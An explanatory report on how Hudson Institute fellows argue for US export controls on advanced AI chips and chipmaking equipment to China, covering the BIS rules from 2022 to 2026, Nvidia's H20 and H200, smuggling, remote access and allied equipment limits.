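# The Hudson Institute on US semiconductor export controls against China

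## The export controls and the Hudson fellows who write about them

The Hudson Institute is a conservative think tank in Washington. Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist, founded it in 1961, and much of its work concerns defence and foreign policy. Since October 2022, several of its fellows have argued that the United States should deny China the advanced chips used to train and run AI models, and the machines that make those chips. The fellows write under their own names, so the arguments are theirs and not the institute's.

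The Hudson fellows write about export controls, which are rules that forbid sending listed goods, software or know-how abroad without a government licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. It also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that cannot buy controlled US items without a licence. Chips came under these rules because AI depends on compute, the processing power available to train and run models.

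### The rules of October 2022

BIS released the first of the current rules on October 7, 2022. Earlier controls had targeted military buyers in China, with poor results. In 2015 the Obama administration barred Intel from selling its Xeon processors to the National University of Defense Technology, a Chinese military institution that builds supercomputers. According to *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, shell companies bought the processors instead, and the university kept building supercomputers with them. The 2022 rules stopped distinguishing between civilian and military buyers. Sellers now needed a licence to supply high-end AI chips to any customer in China, including American companies with data centers there, and officials told them to expect a refusal.

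The 2022 rule covered chips that could both perform at least 300 trillion operations per second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The rule included the data-exchange condition because developers train large models on thousands of linked chips. This condition left Chinese buyers free to import fast chips for game consoles and other single machines.

The rules also restricted chipmaking equipment, which comes chiefly from US, Dutch and Japanese firms. BIS set a different threshold for each type of chip. For logic chips, which do the calculating, it restricted equipment for manufacturing processes of roughly 16 nanometers and below (a smaller number means a newer process). For the two main kinds of memory chip, the thresholds were 18 nanometers and below for DRAM and 128 layers and above for NAND. Chinese plants already making chips that advanced lost access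 to some older machines as well. Exporters also needed licences for parts that Chinese firms could use to build their own chipmaking equipment.

These machines need constant attention from their suppliers' engineers, who advise, troubleshoot and repair on site. BIS therefore barred "US persons" from supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence, even where the equipment came from another country. The category includes US citizens, permanent residents and American companies.

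Most advanced chips are made outside the United States, so a rule limited to American shipments would have achieved little. BIS relied on the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology. Suppose a Chinese company designs an AI chip above the threshold and sends the design to a plant in Taiwan. The designers have very likely used American software, which dominates the market, and the plant uses American machines, since no advanced plant runs without them. Using either brings the finished chip under US rules, so the plant needs a US licence to deliver it. A plant that ignored the requirement would risk losing its supply of American equipment. The rule also stops non-American chip designers from taking the sales that American companies have lost.

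### What the 2023 and 2024 updates added

Nvidia, the American company whose chips made up about 95 percent of AI chip sales in China by one estimate that CSIS cited, responded to the 2022 limits with China-specific chips, designed to fall just under the limits so that it could sell them there. The first two were the A800 and the H800, versions of its A100 and H100. Because the 2022 rule applied only to chips that met both conditions, Nvidia only had to slow the link between chips. The A800's link ran at 400 gigabytes per second, well below the 600 threshold.

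The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed that route in October 2023. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force from November 17, replaced the link-speed condition with two measures: total processing performance, and performance density, which relates processing to chip size. The A800 and H800 now needed licences. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned that if Nvidia redesigned a chip to avoid the new limits, she would control it "the very next day".

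In the 2023 update, BIS also extended the chip controls to more than 40 additional countries to prevent diversion, the delivery of a controlled chip to a buyer or country other than the one declared. A buyer with its headquarters or parent company in China faced a presumption of refusal wherever the shipment was going.

BIS also had to address chipmaking equipment. Manufacturers print circuits onto silicon with lithography machines, which use either deep ultraviolet (DUV) light or, in the newer generation, extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. China has never been able to buy EUV machines. In 2023 Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, sold a phone with a 7-nanometer processor, well beyond the limit BIS had set. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, had made the processor on DUV machines by splitting each fine pattern into several coarser exposures. BIS issued a second rule on equipment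 alongside the chip rule, and the Netherlands agreed to restrict exports of its most advanced DUV machines.

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) barred sales to China of all but the older types of high-bandwidth memory in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). This memory consists of stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor, and AI chips use it because a fast processor sits idle if data reaches it too slowly. Three companies, two of them South Korean, made nearly all of it in 2023. BIS also applied the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment, because American toolmakers had been able to supply Chinese plants legally from overseas factories as long as no US person took part. It added 140 companies to the Entity List at the same time.

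In 2024, BIS also told exporters to treat a physical connection between an advanced chip plant and an older one as a warning sign. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, SMIC had joined two such plants with an enclosed bridge, and an overhead track carried silicon wafers between them. Under a literal reading of the earlier rules, suppliers could sell to the older plant, even though in practice it worked as part of the advanced one.

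### How the H20 fit under the limits

The replacement for the A800 and H800 was the H20, and its specifications show exactly where the 2023 limits lay. The first measure, total processing performance, is calculated as follows:

total processing performance = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length)

Chip designers count each multiply-and-add step as two operations, so the first two terms together are the speed printed on a datasheet. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number that the chip multiplies. Multiplying by it stops a manufacturer from making a chip look slower or faster by quoting its speed in a different number format. The rule ignores any speed a chip gains by skipping zeros. Performance density is the total divided by the area of the chip's processor in square millimeters.

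Tom's Hardware's *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around US export bans* reproduced the H20's figures from a seller's listing: 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, or 296 trillion at 8 bits. Both give the same total:

148 × 16 = 296 × 8 = 2,368

A data-center chip needed a licence if it met any one of four tests. Nvidia lists the H100's processor at 814 square millimeters, and TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) reported that the H20 is a cut-down H100 on the same piece of silicon. The H20's density is therefore 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9, which TweakTown also reported.

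| Total processing performance | Performance density | The H20 (2,368 and 2.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | processing too low |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | density too low |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | processing too low, by 32 |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | density too low |

The chip missed the third test by little more than one percent. The large processor helped with the fourth: on a piece of silicon smaller than 740 square millimeters, the same speed would have pushed the density to 3.2 and brought the H20 under control. Chips that met only the third or fourth test could still qualify for an exception if the seller notified BIS first, but the H20 did not need even that. (Some accounts, CSIS's among them, describe the 2023 change as a cut in the processing limit from 4,800 to 1,600. In the rule's text 4,800 remains the limit for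 processing taken alone, and the lower numbers apply only in combination with density.)

None of the four tests includes memory. In the H20, Nvidia improved on the H100's memory but removed most of its processing power. The H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory and can read 4 terabytes per second, compared with 80 gigabytes and a little over 3 terabytes per second in Nvidia's early specifications for the H100. By the same specifications, the H100's total processing performance is about 16,000, nearly seven times the H20's.

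The H20 is weak at training models, which depends mostly on raw processing power. Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, is often limited instead by how fast the chip can read the model from memory. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) reported that one of Nvidia's new chips for China ran language models over 20 percent faster than the H100, and its headline names the H20. It appeared on November 9, 2023, eight days before the rule took effect, when Nvidia already had samples.

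Analysts in this debate often add up mixed stocks of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would do the same work. By processing performance, an H20 counts as about a seventh of an H100, which is fair for training but greatly understates its usefulness for inference.

### Policy since January 2025

The three rules above came from the Biden administration. What followed was less steady.

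- January 2025: the outgoing administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted the world's countries into tiers and capped the compute that most of them could import. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it.
- April 9, 2025: the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, along with any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or its link speed. Nvidia (2025) took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments.
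- July 14, 2025: Nvidia said that it would apply to sell the H20 again, after the White House had assured it of licences.
- September 30, 2025: BIS extended the Entity List to companies that listed organisations own by half or more. It suspended the extension that November, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension through January 10, 2027.
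- December 2025: the administration approved sales to China of the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* put its processing power at over six times the H20's.
- January 15, 2026: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms. The bureau required sellers to show, among other things, that the exports would not reduce the supply of chips to American customers and that an independent laboratory in the United States had tested the product.
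- November 16, 2026: BIS filed a rule on remote access, which means renting computing power on chips that stay in a data center outside the renter's country. It took effect on November 19, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary.

*Back to the Future*, a note from Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, distinguishes two approaches to export controls. Under "freeze-in-place", the United States keeps the export limit fixed while its own chips improve. Under a "sliding scale", the limit rises as Chinese chips improve, so that American companies can keep competing with Huawei. The Biden rules followed the first approach. The sales of the H20 and H200 lean towards the second, although the Trump administration has also used chip licences as leverage in trade talks.

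The choice has large effects because chips improve quickly. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-center chips has doubled every 1.43 years. At that pace, the gap between a chip held at a fixed limit and the best chip grows about fourfold in three years, even if the rules don't change. The same researchers estimated that the recent loosening of the controls could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times.

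### The Hudson authors

Five fellows account for most of the writing on the subject. Their backgrounds differ, and so does what they know at first hand.

David Feith's government work came closest to chip policy. He was a deputy assistant secretary of state for East Asia in the first Trump administration. In 2025, during the second, he was senior director for technology and national security on the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. By October 16 of that year, he was appearing at Hudson events as a senior fellow. His official Hudson biography, *David Feith*, lists export controls among his specialities. It also mentions consulting for unnamed "financial and corporate clients" and an affiliation with the Center for a New American Security, another think tank active in this debate.

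Arthur Herman is a historian known for *Freedom's Forge* (2012), a book on American industry in the Second World War. Like Feith, he has served on the National Security Council. Both have worked in the field they judge when they write about chip policy, so they know how officials reach such decisions and perhaps also have a stake in how those decisions look afterwards.

Bryan Clark, a former US Navy officer, directs Hudson's Center for Defense Concepts and Technology and approaches chips from a background in military planning. Jonathan Ward wrote *China's Vision of Victory* (2019) and *The Decisive Decade* (2023), both about long-term competition with China. Michael Sobolik, who wrote *Countering China's Great Game* (2024), was previously an aide to Senator Ted Cruz.

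## The case for keeping advanced AI chips from China

The week after BIS released the October 2022 rules, Herman welcomed them in a Forbes article, *The Chip War with China Is Just Getting Started*, as a strategy that could stop a high-tech rival "in its tracks". As an early effect, he cited a Bloomberg report that Americans were already leaving Chinese chip plants, where the new rules restricted their work.

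Herman gave the Biden administration little credit for the idea. He wrote that while he was at the National Security Council, the Trump administration had used the foreign direct product rule to slow Huawei's expansion in 5G mobile networks. That campaign targeted a single company, but in 2022 BIS applied the same rule to Chinese AI and supercomputing as a whole, so even a South Korean chipmaker could not supply them with advanced chips.

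Most of the article, though, is about American dependence on foreign chips and materials, which the controls could not fix. Taiwan made 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, and a Chinese move against the island would cut off American buyers no matter how few chips China itself could import. Congress had just voted $52 billion in subsidies for domestic chipmaking, and TSMC, Taiwan's leading chip manufacturer, had agreed to build a plant in Arizona. Herman thought this was not enough, because the new plants would still need materials from abroad. China was the main supplier of tungsten, the largest producer of aluminum and the source of more than 95 percent of raw gallium, a metal used in some chips. He compared the United States to Britain in the two world wars, when German attacks on shipping nearly starved a country that depended on imports.

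Gallium is a real point of dependence, but copper is not obviously one, since Herman's evidence is that China buys a great deal of it from Chile. Still, he is right on his main point that export controls restrict China's purchases without reducing what the United States has to import.

### Sobolik on selling the H20

By the summer of 2025, Washington was arguing about exceptions to the export controls. On August 11, President Trump confirmed that Nvidia could sell China the H20, a chip designed to comply with the 2023 limits, if it gave the US government 15 percent of the proceeds. Michael Sobolik attacked the deal that month in *America Hands China an AI Advantage*, published in The Dispatch.

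Sobolik distinguished a trade dispute, in which both sides can gain and a profitable sale is a good one, from a strategic rivalry, in which each side's position relative to the other matters most. In a rivalry, a sale that strengthens the rival more than the seller is a loss at almost any price. Sobolik said in Daily Caller News Foundation's *How Trump's China Chips Gambit Could Backfire* that Trump was trying to win the trade dispute and "not necessarily a Cold War". On this view, a few billion dollars for the Treasury could not make up for the computing power China would gain.

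Sobolik also objected that the revenue share gave the government a financial interest in approving sales, when the officials who decide on export licences are supposed to weigh only security. The same objection applies to the H200, on which the government takes 25 percent through a tariff on chips that pass through the United States on their way to China.

Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia, had persuaded Trump by claiming that the controls had failed and that sales would keep China dependent on outdated American technology. Sobolik disputed the first claim by quoting Chinese executives. The head of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had said that money was never the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". A senior executive at Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, said much the same in April 2025.

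A narrower, technical question is whether the H20 was outdated. A White House spokesman told the Daily Caller News Foundation that China already had chips that competed with it. Sobolik cited John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, who held that the H20 outperformed those chips. He also called the H20 Nvidia's most powerful chip for inference, which is an overstatement. The H20's memory gave it an edge over the H100 at inference, but Nvidia was by then selling Blackwell, its newer generation of chips. Sobolik himself later quoted Huang calling Blackwell "the king of inference today".

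The military argument matters most to Sobolik. Huang had said that China's armed forces did not need Nvidia's chips. According to MacKenzie's *National Security Leaders Urge Commerce to Restrict H20s*, twenty former officials and security experts, including David Feith, urged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in late July 2025 to block the sales. Sobolik also signed a letter to Lutnick that summer, warning that the Chinese military would end up using H20s sold to civilian companies. Days later, he wrote, news broke that the military had made several procurement requests for the H20 and other Nvidia hardware.

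Those requests are good evidence against Huang, since an army that did not need the chips would probably not have asked for them, but they don't show that it received them. Sobolik's other examples concern Chinese military AI more broadly: robot dogs carrying rifles in an exercise with Cambodia, and a simulation system for drone training that uses DeepSeek's model. These show the military's interest in AI, but not how much of the work depended on American chips. In 2026 he returned to the subject in the Wall Street Journal, under a line saying that China had "already leveraged American chips for military training", which is a stronger claim than the documented requests support.

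That later piece, Sobolik's *We Should Starve Adversaries of AI Compute*, replied to Neil Chilson, who had argued that tighter limits would make American companies less competitive. Sobolik answered that the controls did not seem to be materially harming Nvidia, and quoted Huang's boast from February 2026 that demand for computing was "growing exponentially". This is a fair answer to the fear that the controls would cripple Nvidia, but it doesn't show that they cost the company nothing. Nvidia had to write off H20 stock in 2025, and it might have grown faster with Chinese customers.

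### Feith's argument from compute

Sobolik argued against particular sales. On June 11, 2026, before the Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, gave a general reason for refusing them. His argument has four steps:

1. Talent, capital, energy, data and compute will all affect the AI race, but compute is likely to decide it.
2. China has less compute than the United States and its allies, and its chips are worse.
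3. Compute is therefore China's main chokepoint, the place where outside pressure does most to hold it back.
4. The American lead will last only if policy preserves it, and export controls are the means.

Feith told the senators that the race matters because of what he called personalized power. AI can fit a medical treatment to one patient. It can also help an army find and kill particular people, as Israel did on the first night of its 2025 war with Iran, when it struck dozens of Iranian military and nuclear leaders. And a government can use it to combine a citizen's voice recordings, location, purchases and medical records. Feith fears that China will build such a system without legal restraints and then export it.

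The argument depends most on its first step, which is also the least supported. Feith's reason is that scale is an advantage in AI, because a company with more compute can train larger models, run more experiments and serve more users. He conceded that China has excellent engineers, abundant energy and a government willing to spend. He did not estimate how far a given shortage of chips sets a Chinese developer back, so it is hard to say whether the American advantage amounts to months or years.

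Like Sobolik, he relied on Chinese executives for evidence that the shortage hurts. Leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have all described limited access to advanced chips as their major constraint. Executives may have reasons to complain, such as wanting state support, but prices also suggest that the chips are scarce and hard to replace. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report, cites a person familiar with the market who said that sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s by the end of October 2026, about three times the price a year earlier.

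In his testimony, Feith also accused Chinese developers of large-scale distillation, which means putting huge numbers of questions to a rival's model and training their own model on the answers. He presented this as theft, but it also lets developers get part of the benefit of someone else's compute without owning the chips. A lead in compute may therefore turn into a smaller lead in models than the chip figures suggest.

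### What the chip figures measure

Feith supported the second step with two sets of figures from other sources. The figures on chip quality come from *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which Chris McGuire wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025. Among existing products, it puts Nvidia's leading chips at five to eight times the power of Huawei's best. It forecasts from the companies' roadmaps that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027, though either company could miss its plans. Feith added that Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950PR, still lagged behind the H100, which Nvidia released in 2022.

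A country with weaker chips could in principle make up the difference by building more of them. Feith's figures on quantity, which he took from *The B30A Decision* by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, suggest that Huawei can't. They count chips in B300-equivalents, after one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips:

| Estimated output in 2026 | B300-equivalents | Share of the US figure |
|---|---|---|
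| United States | 6.89 million | 100% |
| Huawei, low estimate | 62,000 | 0.9% |
| Huawei, high estimate | 160,000 | 2.3% |

Feith rounded this to 1 to 2 percent. The unit already accounts for the weakness of Huawei's chips, so multiplying the two gaps together would count that weakness twice.

The table shows one year's production, not China's total compute, which also includes chips that Chinese companies bought legally, stockpiled or smuggled in earlier years. In his testimony, Feith cited a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025 and said this was about a third of China's total, which implies a total of about two million. A B300 does the work of several H100s. Even if each B300 counted as four H100s, the high estimate of Huawei's 2026 production would be 640,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of what China already had.

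So the figure of 1 to 2 percent is a poor guide to how the two countries compare today. It better describes how they would compare if China had to depend on Huawei, which is what Feith wants. The low figure also makes the decision on each foreign chip more important, since large-scale imports would exceed Huawei's production.

### The verdict on the H20 and H200, and what has reached China

Feith judged the Trump administration's decisions on chip sales by that standard. He approved of the April 2025 restriction on the H20. He was in government that year, so he may have contributed to the decision. He considered the July reversal a mistake and the December approval of the H200 a further step in the wrong direction. He told the senators that the H200, though not Nvidia's best chip, was "far beyond anything China can produce at scale".

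His remedy for direct sales was the AI Overwatch Act, a bill Chilson had opposed. It would write limits on the most capable chips into law and make the Commerce Department notify Congress before approving sensitive licences. In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire (2026) expected Congress to pass it by the end of the year, with a ban on Blackwell sales to China lasting at least 18 months.

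When Feith testified, the latest information was that no H200s had reached China as of April. He suggested several possible reasons. Some officials in Beijing might want to force Chinese developers to use Huawei's chips. Others might see no need for the H200 because companies were getting better chips by other routes, or might be holding out for Blackwells. Sobolik had seen a similar motive a year earlier when Beijing suddenly raised security concerns about the H20, which he thought was an attempt to "shake Nvidia down" for better chips.

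Deliveries began that summer. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). The American licences allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). By early November several large internet companies had about 10,000 each, and AsiaOne, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports.

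On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter to October 25 and had stopped shipping them. She gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Her figure is hard to reconcile with the reported Hong Kong stockpile of 600,000 chips. It would come to $4,000 a chip, while server prices a year earlier implied more than $30,000. Either Nvidia recorded most of those sales in other quarters or has yet to record them, or the stockpile is smaller than the two people said.

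If the number is roughly right, the stockpile of 600,000 H200s would add about 30 percent to the two million H100-equivalents that Feith's figures imply, since an H200 has about the same processing power as an H100. The deliveries known so far would add a few percent at most.

Beijing's conduct best fits Feith's first explanation. In July, Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should prefer Chinese processors for inference. Beijing would have had little reason to make that distinction if it were only bargaining for Blackwells. China has gone without most of the H200s that Washington agreed to sell, which is the outcome the fellows wanted, but it did so through its own decision, which it could reverse at any time.

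Chinese demand has meanwhile moved to weaker chips that need no exception. In October 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export limits, with a combined list price above $35 billion.

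## Smuggling, rented computing and allied chipmaking equipment

Chinese companies also obtain computing power without Washington's approval. In his June 2026 testimony, Feith said they smuggle chips, buy them through subsidiaries abroad, and rent time on chips in other countries. He also criticized the Commerce Department for adding few names to the Entity List and for shelving its rule on affiliates. He thought the gap in controls on chipmaking equipment might matter most, because China could use the equipment to make its own advanced chips. He mainly proposed a package of bills, most of them aimed at a single gap.

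### Smuggled chips

Feith took his smuggling figures from *Diversion and Resale*, which Isabel Juniewicz published in April 2026 for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. She estimated that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000.

Feith's figure of about a third applies only to the median estimate of smuggled chips. It implies that China had about 1.3 million H100-equivalents from other sources, in which case smuggled chips could have made up between less than a fifth and more than half of the total. At the low end, China relied mostly on legal purchases and its own chips, and better enforcement would have reduced its supply fairly little. At the high end, enforcement would have mattered more than most licensing decisions.

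In the largest known case, federal prosecutors in March 2026 charged a co-founder and board director of Super Micro, a server maker that is one of Nvidia's largest customers, over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to move servers with restricted Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia. At roughly $30,000 a chip, the price implied by mainland server sales in 2025, that sum would buy about 80,000 chips. This is an eighth of the median estimate, or somewhat more if the servers held newer chips. Either many other shipments escaped notice, or the true total is closer to the low end of the range.

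Feith also cited a Reuters report that Super Micro's buyers included two Chinese universities with close ties to the People's Liberation Army, both already on the Entity List. The report supports Sobolik's military argument better than the procurement requests he relied on, because these buyers reportedly received their servers.

Feith's remedy was the Chip Security Act, which would require chipmakers to adopt technical measures against diversion. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), the act would make the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad. Nvidia has already taken a step in this direction, announcing on November 30 that cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips must adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors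 for US government audits. The software can't report from a server that is still in its box, but a long gap in reporting would be a reason to inspect.

### The Megaspeed inquiry

The inquiry into Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, concerns boxed servers. In June, Feith had cited a Bloomberg investigation of the company when he complained that Commerce had opened no known major investigation in Southeast Asia and had apparently sought no new Entity List entries there.

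According to McGuire, who draws on reporting by the New York Times, Megaspeed's ownership passed to a newly incorporated company in Singapore three weeks after the October 2023 update extended the controls to Chinese buyers in every country. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and no experience running data centers, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. Even so, Alibaba committed to being its main customer, and Megaspeed then secured billions of dollars in financing. Suppliers shipped chips to it without a licence because on paper it was Singaporean.

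Investigators have to establish whether Megaspeed was really a Chinese company, in which case the sales needed licences, and, separately, whether it sent chips on to China.

Jensen Huang, who had lost and then regained his post as Nvidia's chief executive in November, testified before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3. He conceded that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026), but said that Nvidia had complied with the export rules and had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled its chips. He said Nvidia had tried to inspect its shipments to Megaspeed until "we got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes". Nvidia's general counsel then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list, according to an Associated Press report in The Korea Times (*Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*,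 2026). The Justice Department is also investigating.

McGuire writes that Nvidia reportedly added Megaspeed to that list in June 2025, but that other Nvidia customers continued to supply it. One possible supplier is Aivres, the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. Nvidia's customers can sell AI chips to Aivres without a licence, because the controls don't cover sales to Chinese firms inside the United States.

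Senators also failed to learn how many chips Megaspeed received, which McGuire considered the most important question of the week. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats are seeking records on how officials handled the case.

### Chinese subsidiaries abroad

After May 2025, Chinese companies may not have needed to hide their ownership to buy Blackwell chips abroad. Feith traced this gap to the AI Diffusion Rule, which had absorbed an older restriction on Chinese-owned buyers in other countries. When the Trump administration stopped enforcing the rule, that restriction lapsed too. Companies in China still could not buy Blackwells, but their subsidiaries in Malaysia or Singapore apparently could.

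On May 31, 2026, BIS stated that such sales require a licence. Feith asked why BIS needed to say so when President Trump had repeatedly ruled out Blackwell chips for Chinese buyers. He concluded that Chinese companies had been using the gap for months. He wanted Congress to find out what suppliers had shipped, to whom, and on what advice from BIS. He also suspected that a similar gap in chip manufacturing let Chinese firms order advanced chips from TSMC and Samsung.

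BIS acted on both points in a rule that took effect on November 19. The rule formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule and restored the earlier licence requirements, according to Morrison Foerster. It also went further than Feith had asked by requiring a licence to export advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States and the exporter reports the sale. Because the requirement depends on the destination, a company with paperwork like Megaspeed's would no longer be exempt for being Singaporean.

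BIS already presumed that an advanced logic chip a plant makes for an unapproved designer is a restricted data-center chip. The new rule gives plants fewer ways to rebut that presumption. According to McGuire, BIS had not been fully enforcing these restrictions, which stop Chinese shell companies from having AI chips made at TSMC and Samsung.

### Remote access

Chinese companies can rent access to chips in Southeast Asia, the Middle East or, in Feith's example, Ashburn, Virginia. The Biden administration restricted this in its last days, but the Trump administration undid the restriction. Feith supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend export-control law to cover renting access to chips as well as shipping them.

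BIS used existing law by attaching a condition to the chips. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a chip will go to a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or certain other countries. The condition still applies after delivery. If a data center in Malaysia bought its chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese developer, the change of use can also require a licence.

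The rule sets the threshold at 12 million in total processing performance, the same measure that BIS used for its 2023 chip limits. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the arithmetic is:

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s

This limit is low, since the roughly 10,000 H200s that ByteDance reportedly received this year would be about thirteen times the amount allowed. BIS adds together data centers that operate as a linked whole, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting one customer's work among them. A Chinese developer might still be able to rent smaller amounts of computing from many unconnected operators. That would help it run finished models more than train large ones, because training a large model takes thousands of linked chips.

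Data centers that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, to get a licence. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier rental arrangements "contestable", so operators may well challenge them. The gap Feith illustrated with Ashburn seems to remain open, because the rule applies to exports, reexports and transfers abroad, and an American data center that buys its chips in the United States does none of these. Closing that gap would probably take legislation.

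No public evidence connects Feith's testimony to the drafting of the rule, although he had called for action on all these points five months earlier. BIS (2026) stated that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations remarked in Stan (2026), *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Feith had once worked at the National Security Council, but he had left government by October 2025. The Megaspeed affair better explains the rule's timing. The New York Times published its investigation on November 10, and BIS filed the rule six days later, when lawyers were already predicting close scrutiny from Congress.

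### The Entity List and the Affiliates Rule

Officials have done much less with the Entity List. Feith told the senators that BIS was on course to add fewer names to it in 2026 than in any year of the past decade, even as evidence of smuggling mounted. BIS had reportedly sent private letters restricting business with one Chinese chip plant, but he didn't consider the letters a substitute for public listings, which every exporter can see. His candidates for listing included SMEE, China's leading maker of lithography machines, and dozens of plants that reportedly make restricted chips for Huawei.

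The list covers only the companies it names, so a listed company can keep buying through a subsidiary that BIS has not yet identified. The Affiliates Rule, which BIS suspended in November 2025, would have covered such subsidiaries automatically. Feith blamed the suspension on Beijing's threats of retaliation.

None of the bills Feith recommended would restore the rule. He instead asked Congress to question Commerce about the rule and about whether BIS has enough staff, technical expertise and intelligence support. Even if the rule had been in force, it might not have stopped sales to Aivres, since Feith described it as applying to foreign companies and Aivres is in the United States.

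### Chipmaking equipment from the Netherlands and Japan

Feith said chipmaking equipment was possibly "the most important export-control issue of all". An imported chip gives China a fixed amount of compute, whereas a machine can produce chips for years, and Chinese engineers can learn from it how to make more. With enough machines, China could also compete for customers in other countries.

Feith's best evidence that such controls work is the continuing ban on selling EUV machines to China. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines, and Feith attributes the ban to American coordination with the Dutch government since 2019. Huawei's low output, on which he bases his whole argument about compute, results in large part from this ban.

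The controls on older equipment are looser. Japan began requiring licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands followed that September with licences for ASML's more advanced immersion DUV machines, which print finer patterns by putting a film of water between the lens and the silicon. China can still buy some immersion machines, which McGuire ranks as the most sophisticated chipmaking tools available to it. The remaining trade matters because SMIC used DUV machines to make Huawei's 7-nanometer processor.

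Feith argued Dutch and Japanese suppliers undercut American ones by selling China tools, components and servicing. He also said American companies were still exporting from overseas factories, a route BIS had tried to close in December 2024.

The MATCH Act would press the two allies to adopt American limits within 150 days. After that, Washington could apply its rules directly to foreign machines that rely on American technology, by the same reasoning as the foreign direct product rule. The bill would ban exports of all immersion DUV machines to China. It also covers support for machines that Chinese plants already own, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026).

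Negotiators have since softened the part on servicing. An earlier version banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but Faisal reports that they would now need American permission instead. The concession is significant because the machines depend heavily on their makers' engineers. It also returns the decision to the Commerce Department, whose judgment Feith had just told Congress to watch more closely.

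ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue this year, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts its potential lost sales at up to $9 billion. The Dutch government also objects on principle. In late November its foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing that the Netherlands must make its own decisions on export controls. Prime Minister Rob Jetten then called the bill "extremely unwise", according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). The Chinese state owns that outlet, which has strong reason to play up a quarrel between allies, but it names the officials it quotes and gives dates. Other analysts dispute whether such pressure backfires. Either way, the voluntary alignment that Feith would prefer doesn't look close.

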